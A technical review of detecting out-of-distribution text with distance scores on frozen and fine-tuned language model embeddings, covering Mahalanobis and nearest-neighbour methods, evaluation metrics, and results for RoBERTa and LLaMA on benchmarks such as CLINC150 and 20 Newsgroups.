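# Detecting unfamiliar text with the embeddings of pretrained large language models

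## How distance in a frozen model's embeddings flags unfamiliar text

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a machine-learning system differs in kind from the examples its developers prepared it for. One family of methods for text uses a language model to turn each text into a vector (a list of numbers). Texts of the same kind tend to have vectors that are close together, so a detector can flag a new text as unfamiliar if its vector is far from those of a collection of known examples. The idea comes from work on image classifiers and then on small language models. Since 2023, researchers have also tried it on pretrained large language models without fine-tuning them.

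*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) describes a personal finance dialogue system that sorts each message into one of a fixed list of intents, such as asking for an account balance. Customers don't know the list, so some will type requests outside it, such as "how are my sports teams doing". A plain classifier has no "none of these" option, so it outputs whichever intent scores highest, and the customer gets an unrelated reply instead of a polite refusal. To measure the problem, Larson and colleagues collected 22,500 queries covering 150 intents, plus 1,200 out-of-scope queries in the same style. They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from Google, to recognise the intents. It classified 96.2% of the in-scope queries correctly, but treating queries below a confidence cut-off as out of scope caught only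 52.3% of the out-of-scope ones. Their dataset, CLINC150, is still a standard test and is used in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026).

Queries that the bank's assistant should handle are in-distribution (ID), and a stored sample of them is the reference set. Out-of-distribution (OOD) text differs in kind from that sample, so whether a text is unfamiliar depends on the chosen reference set. A sports question is OOD for the bank's assistant even though the large language model processed a lot of text about sports in pretraining. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) explicitly defines ID data relative to the dataset of interest, not the pretraining data.

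### From text to a single vector

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "positive" splitting into "posi" and "tive". The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes one vector per token, called the token's hidden state. Ten tokens in a model with 32 layers produce 320 hidden states. A detector that compares whole texts needs one vector for each text, called its embedding, so the detector's designer has to choose a layer and a pooling rule, which turns that layer's hidden states into one embedding. Common pooling rules take a single token's hidden state or average the hidden states of all the tokens.

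The choice of token depends on the architecture. BERT and its successor RoBERTa are encoders. *Large Language Models for Anomaly and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xu and Ding, 2024) describes encoder-only models as strong at representing text, and newer models as mostly designed to generate it. An encoder learns by filling in missing words, and the hidden state at every position can draw on the words on both sides. Its input starts with a special marker that doesn't stand for a word, and researchers usually take that marker's hidden state as the embedding of the text.

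The first token's hidden state would be useless for this purpose in a decoder-only model such as GPT-3 or LLaMA. These models learn to predict the next token, so the computation at each position can use only that token and the ones before it. In "I would like to make a transfer", the hidden state at "I" is the same whatever comes after. Only the last token's hidden state can depend on the entire sentence, which is why Liu, Zhan and colleagues use it for LLaMA. They acknowledge that pretraining shapes this hidden state to predict the next token, so it may not summarize the sentence well. The obvious alternative is to average the hidden states of all the tokens, which reduces the influence of any one token but includes early positions computed with very little context.

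### Three distance scores

Let $h(x)$ be the embedding of a text $x$, and let $h_1,\dots,h_n$ be the embeddings of the reference set. A distance score is a number that increases as $h(x)$ gets farther from the reference embeddings, so a higher score always means less familiar text.

The crudest score is the ordinary (Euclidean) distance from $h(x)$ to the mean $\mu$ of the reference embeddings. Its trouble is that reference embeddings vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others, and a given step means more in a direction where they hardly vary. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

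$$d_{\text{Maha}}(x) = (h(x)-\mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h(x)-\mu)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the reference embeddings vary along each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks differences in directions of wide variation and magnifies them in directions of narrow variation. (Strictly this is the squared distance. Taking the root would not change the ranking of any two texts.)

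Suppose embeddings had only two coordinates, and the reference set had mean $(4,2)$, a variance of 4 along the first coordinate, a variance of 0.25 along the second, and no covariance between them. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then the sum, over both coordinates, of the squared difference from the mean divided by the variance. A text at $(8,2)$ gets $4^2/4 + 0 = 4$, and a text at $(4,4)$ gets $0 + 2^2/0.25 = 16$. The text at $(4,4)$ is closer to the mean in ordinary distance, at 2 units rather than 4, but its Mahalanobis score marks it as much more unfamiliar because reference texts vary far less along the second coordinate.

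In real embeddings, which have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, Mahalanobis distance seems to detect unfamiliar inputs mostly through directions in which the reference data vary little. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) took an image classifier with 512-dimensional embeddings and ranked the directions by how much the reference data varied along them. The top nine directions held about 70% of the variance and were enough to classify the images with 94.1% accuracy, while the other 503 gave only 20.5%. But those 503 were better for detecting unfamiliar images. Mahalanobis distance restricted to them reached an AUROC of 94.1 (50 is chance and 100 is perfect), compared with 88.1 for the top nine and 93.9 for all 512.

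The formula above is label-free: it needs reference texts but not their intents. Its weak spot is easy to picture. If the reference set falls into 150 separate clusters, the overall mean may sit in the empty space between them, and a text that lands there belongs to no intent yet scores as perfectly familiar. With labels one can measure the distance to the nearest class mean $\mu_c$ instead:

$$d_{\text{class}}(x) = \min_{c}\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

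with $\Sigma$ now the variation of texts around their own class means, pooled over all classes. This is the form that Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced for images. Labels turn out to matter less than one might expect. Kamoi and Kobayashi got the same AUROC with and without them, and Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, saw little difference between the two on text, with the label-free version holding up better when reference texts were scarce.

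Scarcity is a real constraint here. With fewer reference texts than coordinates, $\Sigma$ has no inverse at all, and with only slightly more the inverse is unstable. The formula also works best when the embeddings form a roughly Gaussian cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested that assumption on the embeddings of an image classifier and rejected it. They proposed to drop means and covariances altogether and look at individual neighbours. One scales every embedding to length 1, writing $z(x) = h(x)/\lVert h(x)\rVert$, ranks the reference texts by their distance from $z(x)$, and takes the distance to the $k$-th nearest:

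$$d_{k\text{NN}}(x) = \lVert z(x) - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

A small $k$ makes the score sensitive to a single odd reference text, while a large $k$ makes texts from small clusters seem less familiar than they are. Sun and colleagues chose $k = 50$ for one image collection and $k = 200$ for another. Their score wrongly accepted 29% of foreign images on average, compared with 38% for Mahalanobis distance, but neither score was reliably better. Mahalanobis distance did far better on photographs of house numbers (9% against 28%) and far worse on photographs of places (84% against 48%).

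Cosine distance compares only the directions in which two embeddings point and ignores their lengths. Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, use the reference text most similar to the new one, which gives

$$d_{\cos}(x) = 1 - \max_{i}\,\cos(h(x), h_i)$$

For vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance equals $2 - 2\cos$, so cosine distance to the nearest neighbour ranks texts exactly as $d_{k\text{NN}}$ does with $k=1$. Leaving out the 1 in the cosine distance, $1 - \cos$, doesn't change the ranking.

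The signs in these formulas vary across the original papers. Many authors define a confidence score, where higher means more familiar, and some mix this convention with the opposite one. Zhou and colleagues say that higher means more likely OOD, but their formula for the Mahalanobis score has a minus sign in front.

### Threshold, AUROC and FPR95

The bank declines any query whose score $d(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$. The usual method sets $\theta$ so that 95% of ID texts score below it. This requires no OOD examples, which helps because nobody can list in advance everything a customer might ask.

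Researchers mostly want to compare scores without committing to a threshold, so they use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD texts correctly flagged against the share of ID texts wrongly flagged as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly drawn OOD text gets a higher distance score than a randomly drawn ID text, an interpretation also given in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). If three ID texts score 1, 2 and 5, and three OOD texts score 4, 6 and 7, the OOD text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs. The exception is the pair with the ID text at 5 and the OOD text at 4. AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, though many papers report AUROC as a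 percentage.

FPR95 better reflects how a deployed system would perform than AUROC does. It is the share of OOD texts that the system accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID texts, so lower is better. In the toy example, accepting at least 95% of three ID texts means accepting all three, up to the score of 5. The system then also accepts the OOD text at 4, so FPR95 is 1/3. The AUROC for the same six texts is 0.89, which sounds better than accepting a third of the OOD texts. Liu, Zhan and colleagues call this metric FAR@95. Some other papers instead report the share of ID texts that a system rejects when it catches 95% of OOD texts. Podolskiy and colleagues report both versions, and on one dataset the same detector gets 18% by one and 26% by the other.

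Neither measure accounts for how rare OOD texts are. If 20 out of 1,000 customers ask something out of scope, a threshold that accepts 95% of legitimate questions will wrongly reject about 49 of them, while catching at most 20 out-of-scope ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Larson and colleagues consider it worse to wrongly accept a query, because the customer then gets a completely wrong response, whereas a customer whose query is wrongly rejected is only prompted to try again.

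### Kinds of unfamiliar text

Some kinds of OOD text are much harder to detect than others. Liu, Zhan and colleagues call text far-OOD when it comes from another domain or dataset. If the reference set consists of film reviews, "Who was the first American in space?" is far-OOD. Near-OOD text comes from the same domain as the reference set but belongs to a class missing from it. For example, a customer might ask for their account balance when a bank's reference set covers transfers but not balance enquiries.

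In Zhou and colleagues' tests, Mahalanobis distance detected text from other datasets much better than text from a held-out class of the same dataset. They trained classifiers on a set of questions and on a set of newsgroup posts. Against other datasets, AUROC was 99.0 for the questions and 98.3 for the posts. When they held out one class and treated it as OOD, the figures fell to 75.5 and 77.2. Podolskiy and colleagues' detector also made near-OOD mistakes on CLINC150. For example, the dataset has an intent for sending a text message, and the detector accepted a request to read a friend's message as in-scope. Some of the other errors came from wrong labels in the dataset, such as a request for today's weather forecast that was labelled out-of-scope although a weather intent exists.

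Unfamiliar text can also be classified by what has changed. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) divides the features of a text into semantic features, which help to predict its label, and background features, whose distribution is the same whatever the label. A semantic shift introduces new classes, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers. In a background shift, the classes stay the same but the setting changes. For example, film reviews and book reviews can both be classed as positive or negative, and they use similar words of praise, but their subject differs. The two shifts often occur together, and most far-OOD tests mix them. Text length is also a background feature, so a detector can separate two datasets partly because one contains longer texts.

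The distinction matters because detectors differ in which kind of shift they pick up. Arora and colleagues compared a classifier's confidence with perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. Confidence did better on news stories from unseen categories, with an AUROC of 78.9 against 60.2. Perplexity did better on eleven of twelve background shifts, often by a wide margin. With short film reviews as in-distribution text and business reviews as out-of-distribution text, it scored 98.7 against 57.5. A distance score presumably behaves more like perplexity, since an embedding carries genre and style along with topic, and Kamoi and Kobayashi's result on images is consistent with this. Sensitivity to genre and style is not always useful. The film-review classifier was just as accurate on the business reviews as on film reviews, so a detector that flagged all the business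 reviews would have had an excellent AUROC while rejecting texts the classifier could handle.

### Classifier confidence and fine-tuned encoders

The scores that distance has to beat come from a classifier's output. A classifier computes one number per class, a logit $f_i(x)$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the largest of these probabilities as a baseline. With the sign turned so that higher means less familiar, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) score is

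$$d_{\text{MSP}}(x) = 1 - \max_i p_i(x)$$

Flagging out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs by a classifier's probabilities works surprisingly well, because these inputs tend to get lower probabilities than familiar ones. But the probabilities themselves are a poor guide to whether an input is familiar. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

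One cause is that softmax discards the overall size of the logits. Logits of 10 and 2 give exactly the same probabilities as logits of 20 and 12. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keep the size by computing an energy instead, which in its simplest form is

$$d_{\text{energy}}(x) = -\log \sum_i e^{f_i(x)}$$

The energy is about −10 for one of those two pairs of logits and −20 for the other, and the input with the larger logits counts as more familiar. "Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" gives the example of two images, one in-distribution and one out-of-distribution, with softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. On image benchmarks, using energy instead of softmax confidence lowered the average FPR95 from 51% to 33%. But in Zhou and colleagues' tests on text with RoBERTa, the two scores tied at an average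 AUROC of about 94, while Mahalanobis distance reached 98.5.

Both scores need a classifier, but a decoder-only model outputs only a probability for every possible next token. Liu, Zhan and colleagues adapt the scores by using the values for the first token of each class name, such as "posi" for "positive". Unlike a distance score, the adapted scores therefore depend on the class names.

Until 2023, distance scores usually came from a model fine-tuned, or trained further, on the reference task. Podolskiy and colleagues trained RoBERTa to classify the CLINC150 intents, then measured Mahalanobis distance in the resulting embeddings and reached an AUROC of 98.4. Fine-tuning had gathered the queries of each intent into a tight cluster, with the cluster centres at nearly right angles to one another, so out-of-scope queries stood out. Podolskiy and colleagues did not find this pattern in RoBERTa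 without fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues went further with contrastive training, which moves texts of the same class closer together and different classes further apart. Their best version cut the average share of wrongly accepted out-of-distribution (OOD) texts from 7.3% to 1.7%. These results favoured fine-tuning, but Uppaal and colleagues later reported that it may be unnecessary for text from another domain.

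### What a zero-shot detector still needs

Uppaal and colleagues call their detector zero-shot because no data, ID or OOD, updates the model's weights. Liu, Zhan and colleagues call the same property "zero-grad", after the gradients used in training. Elsewhere, "zero-shot" often means that a model does a task without any examples, as when someone asks a chatbot whether a log entry looks abnormal. Xu and Ding treat such prompting as a separate method. A distance detector uses the model's internal vectors instead of prompting it, and it needs a reference set of examples to measure distance from.

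Of the remaining choices, the reference set matters most. If the bank leaves out queries about lost cards, those queries will look unfamiliar, and changing the distance formula won't fix that. Zero-shot methods that use class means also still need labelled texts. Lang, Zheng and colleagues note in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (2023) that research on text has rarely looked at detection without labels. One exception, *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers* (2021), builds a detector from unlabelled text using Mahalanobis distances as input features, though it also explores fine-tuning to improve those features.

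The next choices are the layer, the pooling rule, the distance formula with its $k$ if it has one, and the threshold. Uppaal and colleagues use the second-to-last layer. This is more a convention than a finding, since Lee and colleagues saw that earlier layers of an image classifier often do better than the final one. Setting the threshold requires ID texts that are not in the reference set. A reference text is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero, and the mean and covariance were estimated using it, so a threshold set on the reference texts would be too low and reject too many genuine customers' texts.

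These settings are few compared with the billions of weights that stay fixed, but an experimenter can still tune them. Someone who tries every layer on the OOD test set and reports the best result has used OOD examples, even if the weights never changed. Lee and colleagues made this criticism in 2018 of an earlier detector for images, whose settings depended on samples of the OOD data it was meant to detect.

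## RoBERTa without fine-tuning: the 2023 result

Uppaal and colleagues challenged the usual practice of fine-tuning an encoder before measuring distances at a conference in July 2023. Frozen RoBERTa detected text from other datasets almost perfectly, and fine-tuning made it worse at this. But when the unfamiliar text came from new classes in the same dataset, the frozen model did poorly and fine-tuning helped a great deal.

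*Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers* had already reported results based on Mahalanobis distances in frozen RoBERTa in 2021, although Uppaal and colleagues believed they were the first to measure such distances directly in a pretrained language model. The 2021 paper's AUROC was 0.998 for detecting text from other datasets against a reference set of film reviews, but 0.786 for detecting CLINC150's out-of-scope queries against its own intents. In January 2023, Chen, Yang and colleagues compared frozen and fine-tuned RoBERTa in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* and found the same reversal. Uppaal and colleagues posed the question most directly, tracked detection performance during training under three objectives, and offered a geometric explanation.

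### The experiment

Uppaal and colleagues used RoBERTa-base, which has about 125 million parameters. They computed two scores from the hidden state of the opening marker, just before the classification head: the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, and the distance to the nearest neighbour after scaling embeddings to length 1.

Uppaal and colleagues tested nine pairs of reference set and OOD set. In seven of them, the reference set is 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts on 20 topics. The OOD texts for these seven come from SST-2 (sentences from film reviews), IMDB (whole film reviews), MNLI and RTE (sentence pairs for testing whether one follows from the other), Multi30K (image captions), NewsCategory (news items from HuffPost) and the out-of-scope queries of CLINC150. In the eighth pair, IMDB is the reference set and SST-2 is OOD. Both contain film reviews labelled positive or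 negative, so this is a background shift. For the ninth pair, they divided the classes of NewsCategory into a reference half and an OOD half, keeping near-synonyms such as "Arts" and "Arts & Culture" in the same half.

They compared the frozen model with three kinds of fine-tuning, each lasting ten epochs (passes through the training texts). Cross-entropy training is the standard way to train a classifier, and its loss for each text is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the correct class. Task-adaptive pretraining first spends three epochs on the original fill-in-the-blank exercise, using the reference texts, and then switches to cross-entropy. Supervised contrastive training adds a second loss to cross-entropy. For a text $i$ it is

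$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a\in A(i)}e^{z_i\cdot z_a/\tau}}$$

where $z$ is an embedding of length 1, $A(i)$ contains the other texts in the same training batch, $P(i)$ contains those that share the class of $i$, and the constant $\tau$ sets how strongly the most similar texts dominate. The loss falls as a text becomes more similar to its classmates than to the rest of the batch.

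Another baseline was the best method of Zhou and colleagues. It also pulls texts of the same class together, but it pushes texts of different classes apart only until the distance between them reaches a margin, defined as the largest distance between any two texts of the same class in the batch.

### Text from another dataset

The table gives FPR95 in percent, with Mahalanobis distance as the score. Lower is better.

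| Reference set → OOD set | Frozen | Cross-entropy | Task-adaptive | Supervised contrastive | Margin-based baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups → SST-2 | 0.0 | 8.7 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 1.5 |
| 20 Newsgroups → MNLI | 0.0 | 16.6 | 17.5 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| 20 Newsgroups → RTE | 0.0 | 28.5 | 35.2 | 24.8 | 31.2 |
| 20 Newsgroups → IMDB | 1.2 | 20.6 | 15.9 | 15.0 | 14.4 |
| 20 Newsgroups → Multi30K | 0.0 | 17.5 | 16.7 | 20.1 | 0.5 |
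| 20 Newsgroups → NewsCategory | 0.0 | 23.4 | 24.3 | 21.9 | 38.3 |
| 20 Newsgroups → CLINC150 | 0.0 | 18.9 | 21.3 | 23.0 | 0.5 |
| IMDB → SST-2 | 0.4 | 61.8 | 68.3 | 80.0 | – |

The frozen model does best in every row. With RTE as the OOD dataset, it accepts none of its texts as in-distribution, while the best fine-tuned model accepts about a quarter of them. The difference looks smaller in AUROC, at 1.000 against 0.952. Distance still worked better than the other scores after fine-tuning. For the cross-entropy model on the same pair of datasets, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.945, compared with 0.853 for energy and 0.833 for maximum softmax probability.

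On the 20 Newsgroups pairs, the three objectives differ little. Small batches may be part of the reason. Uppaal and colleagues trained on four texts at a time, and four random texts from 20 equally large classes all belong to different classes about 73% of the time, which leaves the contrastive loss with no texts from the same class to pull together. IMDB has only two classes, so every batch of four contains at least two texts from the same class, and there contrastive training did the most damage of the three.

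The margin-based baseline is probably somewhat weak. With 20 Newsgroups as the reference set, it averages about 16% in the table, whereas Zhou and colleagues reported 6.0% with the larger RoBERTa and a slightly different list of OOD datasets. The frozen model would beat either figure. The baseline has no result for IMDB against SST-2. Zhou and colleagues left that pair out of their tests because a sentiment classifier can handle both datasets and has no need to reject either.

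The "near perfect" result may not extend to other reference sets, since seven of the eight rows share one. Chen and colleagues also found that frozen RoBERTa-base accepted practically no foreign text (0.01%) when the reference set was 20 Newsgroups. With SST-2 as the reference set, it accepted an average of 36% of texts from other tasks, which was better than the 49% for a fine-tuned model but not near perfect. A larger encoder did worse over eight pairs covering background shifts and new classes, where frozen RoBERTa-large had an average FPR95 of 71%, against 50% for RoBERTa-base.

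The results also depend on the choice of score. On IMDB against SST-2, nearest-neighbour distance in the frozen model accepted 21.0% of the OOD texts, while Mahalanobis distance accepted 0.4%.

Most of the figures in the table come from single training runs. Uppaal and colleagues repeated two pairs three times and found no significant difference. Their averages match the single runs to the third decimal in every cell, which is closer than one would expect from separate fine-tuning runs, so this check may be weaker evidence than it seems. The replication by Chen and colleagues is more reassuring because it averages five runs. For IMDB against SST-2, they got 1.5% with the frozen model and 47.8% after fine-tuning.

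### New classes from the same dataset

On the divided NewsCategory dataset, the frozen model's AUROC was 0.550 with Mahalanobis distance, barely above guessing, and 0.816 with nearest neighbours. The main results table lists 0.877 and 0.925 after cross-entropy training, but all eight values in that row are identical to those in the contrastive row, which looks like a copying error. The epoch-by-epoch results give 0.887 and 0.924 for cross-entropy, so training still improved detection with both methods.

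The frozen model's FPR95 was 93.9% with Mahalanobis distance and 84.5% with nearest neighbours. Flagging texts at random would give 95%. Fine-tuning lowered both figures to just under 50%, which is a large improvement but means that the detector still missed nearly half of the unfamiliar texts.

HuffPost items from the same dataset had been perfectly detectable when the reference set was 20 Newsgroups. Similarly, CLINC150's out-of-scope queries are trivial to tell from newsgroup posts, but when Chen and colleagues used CLINC150's own intents as the reference set, the frozen model accepted 73% of these queries and the fine-tuned model accepted 12%. Their average FPR95 across four datasets with unseen classes was 71% for the frozen model and 34% for the fine-tuned one. Across four background shifts, it was 30% for the frozen model and 81% for the fine-tuned one.

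Two scores computed from the same frozen embeddings are surprisingly far apart, at 0.550 and 0.816. One possible cause is the weakness of Mahalanobis distance on near-OOD inputs. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) describes this failure as common and proposes a modified version of the distance. Another possible cause is that the nearest-neighbour score ignores the length of an embedding while the Mahalanobis score does not. In *Mahalanobis++* (2025), Müller and Hein traced the uneven performance of Mahalanobis distance on image models to large variations in embedding length, and found that scaling every embedding to length 1 helped consistently across 44 models. Uppaal and colleagues report no such test for RoBERTa. The gap may also be specific to small models, since Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil found in *Scaling Pretrained Representations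 Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) that the gap between their local and global detectors disappears as frozen models grow.

Part of the frozen model's weakness on new classes comes from how the embedding is computed. When Chen and colleagues replaced the opening marker's hidden state with an average over all tokens in the first and last layers, the frozen model's FPR95 fell from 71% to 48% for new classes but rose from 30% to 36% for background shifts. Fine-tuning still gave better results on new classes, but by a much smaller margin. Uppaal and colleagues saw almost no effect from averaging the tokens, but they tried it only on the 20 Newsgroups pairs, where the frozen model's results were already perfect or nearly so.

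### Domain clusters and class clusters

Uppaal and colleagues explain both results by how training arranges the embeddings. Pretraining groups texts by domain, so each dataset forms its own cluster and a text from elsewhere lies well outside it. The classes within the dataset stay mixed together, so a new class of the same kind of text lands among them. Fine-tuning splits the cluster into one per class, which pulls unseen classes of the same dataset away from the known ones. But the fine-tuned model only partly fits a text from another dataset into one of the known classes, and places it between the class clusters it most resembles.

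The idea that pretraining groups text by domain comes from Aharoni and Goldberg (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*. They took 2,000 sentences from each of five sources (film subtitles, medical documents, European Union law, translations of the Koran and software manuals) and averaged the last layer's hidden states for each sentence. They then used a clustering algorithm to divide these embeddings into five groups without information about their sources, and labelled each group with its most common source. When the embeddings were reduced to their main directions of variation, the labels were correct for 79% of sentences with RoBERTa-base and 88% with BERT-base. Many of the misplaced sentences were short or resembled the group they were placed in, such as a subtitle about a virus that was grouped with the medical texts.

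GPT-2, a decoder-only model, scored 70% in the same test. On the unreduced embeddings it scored only 38%, while RoBERTa-base still reached 70%. Aharoni and Goldberg suggest that the encoders benefit from using the whole sentence at every position. Good results with RoBERTa are therefore weak evidence about larger decoder-only models such as LLaMA.

Uppaal and colleagues' measurements fit the first half of their explanation well. In the frozen model, the class means of 20 Newsgroups point in almost the same direction, 1.5° apart on average, while a typical text lies 4.3° from its own class mean. The classes overlap almost completely. After ten epochs of cross-entropy training, the class means are 92° apart and a text lies about 14° from its own class mean.

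The effect of $k$ in the nearest-neighbour score is further evidence that the frozen model has a single cluster with no classes inside it. With fine-tuned models, detection stayed strong only until $k$ reached the size of a class in 20 Newsgroups, between 400 and 600 texts. Beyond that point, the $k$-th neighbour of a familiar text has to come from another class cluster, so it is no longer much closer than the $k$-th neighbour of an OOD text. The frozen model showed no such drop in detection.

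### Detection during training

The next table shows results during cross-entropy training on three of the pairs. Each cell gives FPR95 with Mahalanobis distance, then the classifier's accuracy on the reference task in brackets, both in percent.

| Reference set → OOD set | Frozen | 1 epoch | 3 epochs | 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups → RTE | 0.0 | 22.1 (79.1) | 22.9 (84.0) | 28.5 (85.8) |
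| IMDB → SST-2 | 0.4 | 25.4 (93.8) | 34.4 (93.7) | 61.8 (93.9) |
| NewsCategory → unseen classes | 93.9 | 62.6 (74.5) | 54.7 (84.2) | 47.9 (89.0) |

Uppaal and colleagues recommend early stopping, which means ending training before detection has declined too far. It helps most on IMDB, where accuracy is as good after one epoch as after ten, but the other nine epochs more than double the share of accepted OOD texts. On 20 Newsgroups, the classifier needs about three epochs to get most of its accuracy, and stopping then avoids a rise of five or six points in FPR95. Early stopping does not come close to restoring the frozen model's performance on either dataset, because most of the decline on 20 Newsgroups, and a good deal of it on IMDB, happens in the first epoch.

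On NewsCategory, however, stopping early worsens detection with Mahalanobis distance, which keeps improving through most of the training. With nearest-neighbour distance, nearly all the gain comes in the first epoch, when AUROC rises from 0.816 to 0.927. It peaks at 0.934 after three epochs and ends at 0.924. A developer who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar text will arrive can't choose the best epoch for detection, but can stop when accuracy on held-out familiar texts levels off, which requires no OOD examples.

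Uppaal and colleagues trained only a classification head on 20 Newsgroups, keeping the embeddings frozen. Accuracy was only about 61% after 100 epochs, compared with 86% after ten epochs of training the whole network.

Using both the frozen and the fine-tuned RoBERTa avoids having to choose between them, but requires processing each text twice. Chen and colleagues computed Mahalanobis distance in each model, put the two scores on a common scale using the mean and standard deviation for familiar texts, and averaged them. The combined score had an average FPR95 of 36.5% over their eight pairs, compared with 50.3% for the frozen model alone and 57.4% for the fine-tuned one. It was somewhat worse than the frozen model on background shifts (37% against 30%) and slightly worse than the fine-tuned one on new classes (36% against 34%).

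### How far the explanation reaches

Domain clusters account well for the frozen model's two results, but the explanation of why fine-tuning hurts detection is weaker. A text that falls between class clusters should be far from every class mean and every reference text, so both scores should detect it. The label-free Mahalanobis distance could miss such a text, but Uppaal and colleagues used the version with class means. Detection can get worse only if some OOD texts fall close to a cluster or some familiar test texts also fall between clusters.

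The 2023 paper's measure of separation increased during cross-entropy training even as detection got worse. The measure is the average angle between OOD texts and the nearest class mean, minus the same average for familiar texts. When the model was trained on 20 Newsgroups, with RTE as the OOD set, it rose from 26.6° after one epoch to 29.7° after ten, while AUROC fell from 0.961 to 0.945. With IMDB as the training set and SST-2 as the OOD set, it nearly doubled, from 8.4° to 15.8°, as AUROC fell from 0.951 to 0.893. This could happen if most OOD texts move away from the class clusters while a minority moves into them, since an average can hide that minority but FPR95 depends on it. The published averages are not enough to tell whether this happened.

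Chen and colleagues offer a different reason, that fine-tuning erases general features of a text which don't help with the task but do distinguish one dataset from another. They trained small classifiers to read two such features from the embeddings: the length of a sentence, and whether someone had swapped two neighbouring words. As RoBERTa trained on SST-2, these classifiers became less accurate, and the AUROC for detecting IMDB reviews fell along with them. (IMDB reviews are about twelve times as long as SST-2 sentences.)

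That is only a correlation, so they also tried to protect the pretrained features during fine-tuning. The most effective method trained the classification head first and then the whole network. It cut the average FPR95 on background shifts from 81% to 60%, still twice the frozen model's 30%, but raised it on new classes from 34% to 42%. Detection of background shifts thus improved at the expense of detecting new classes, as one would expect if task-specific features displace general ones. Uppaal and colleagues report a smaller result consistent with this. When they took the embedding one step later, from inside the classification head, the cross-entropy model's FPR95 on RTE rose from 28.5% to 37.3%. The two explanations are compatible, since a model that has lost the features peculiar to another dataset is less likely to place that dataset's texts away from the class clusters.

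Uppaal and colleagues in effect treat each dataset as a domain, but some of Chen and colleagues' results don't fit that definition. Tweets and Wikipedia comments come from different websites, yet with Wikipedia comments as the reference set, the frozen model accepted 74% of the tweets. By contrast, it accepted only 31% of the OOD requests in ROSTD, a collection of requests to a digital assistant, even though they belong to the same dataset as the reference set. That is a far smaller share than it accepted on the other three datasets with unseen classes. Podolskiy and colleagues describe ROSTD's OOD requests as mostly subjective, under-specified or over-emotional, so they differ from the reference set in style as well as intent, and the frozen model may well be detecting the difference in style.

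Aharoni and Goldberg prefer to define domains by the clusters themselves rather than by where a text was published. That is reasonable for selecting machine translation training data, which was their purpose. But it would be circular as an explanation of OOD detection, because any text the frozen model failed to separate would count as part of the same domain.

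## LLaMA from 7 to 65 billion parameters with frozen weights

Frozen RoBERTa separated datasets almost perfectly but was poor at detecting new classes within a dataset. Liu, Zhan and colleagues tested whether much larger decoder-only models share that weakness, using the four sizes of LLaMA that Meta had released in February 2023. They posted their study that August and revised it in May 2024. Without fine-tuning, all four models detected text from other datasets almost perfectly. The largest model was far better than the other three at detecting unseen intents from the same domain.

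### Models, datasets and scores

The far-OOD tests use either 20 Newsgroups or SST-2 as the reference set. The OOD texts come from the other dataset and from RTE, MNLI, Multi30K, TREC-10 (a set of questions) and WMT16 (English sentences from a translation dataset). IMDB is used as OOD text only when 20 Newsgroups is the reference set, because IMDB and SST-2 share the same task.

The near-OOD tests use the banking and travel domains of CLINC150, with half of each domain's intents in-distribution and the other half OOD. Each domain has 15 intents, according to *Diversity-grounded Channel Prototypical Learning for Out-of-Distribution Intent Detection*, a follow-up by the same group (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2024).

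Liu and colleagues use the hidden state of each text's last token as its embedding. They compute Mahalanobis distance and cosine distance from these embeddings, and they also compute the two scores based on a model's output, maximum softmax probability and energy. They average results over five random seeds. A frozen model doesn't change between runs, so the seeds presumably determine which intents count as known.

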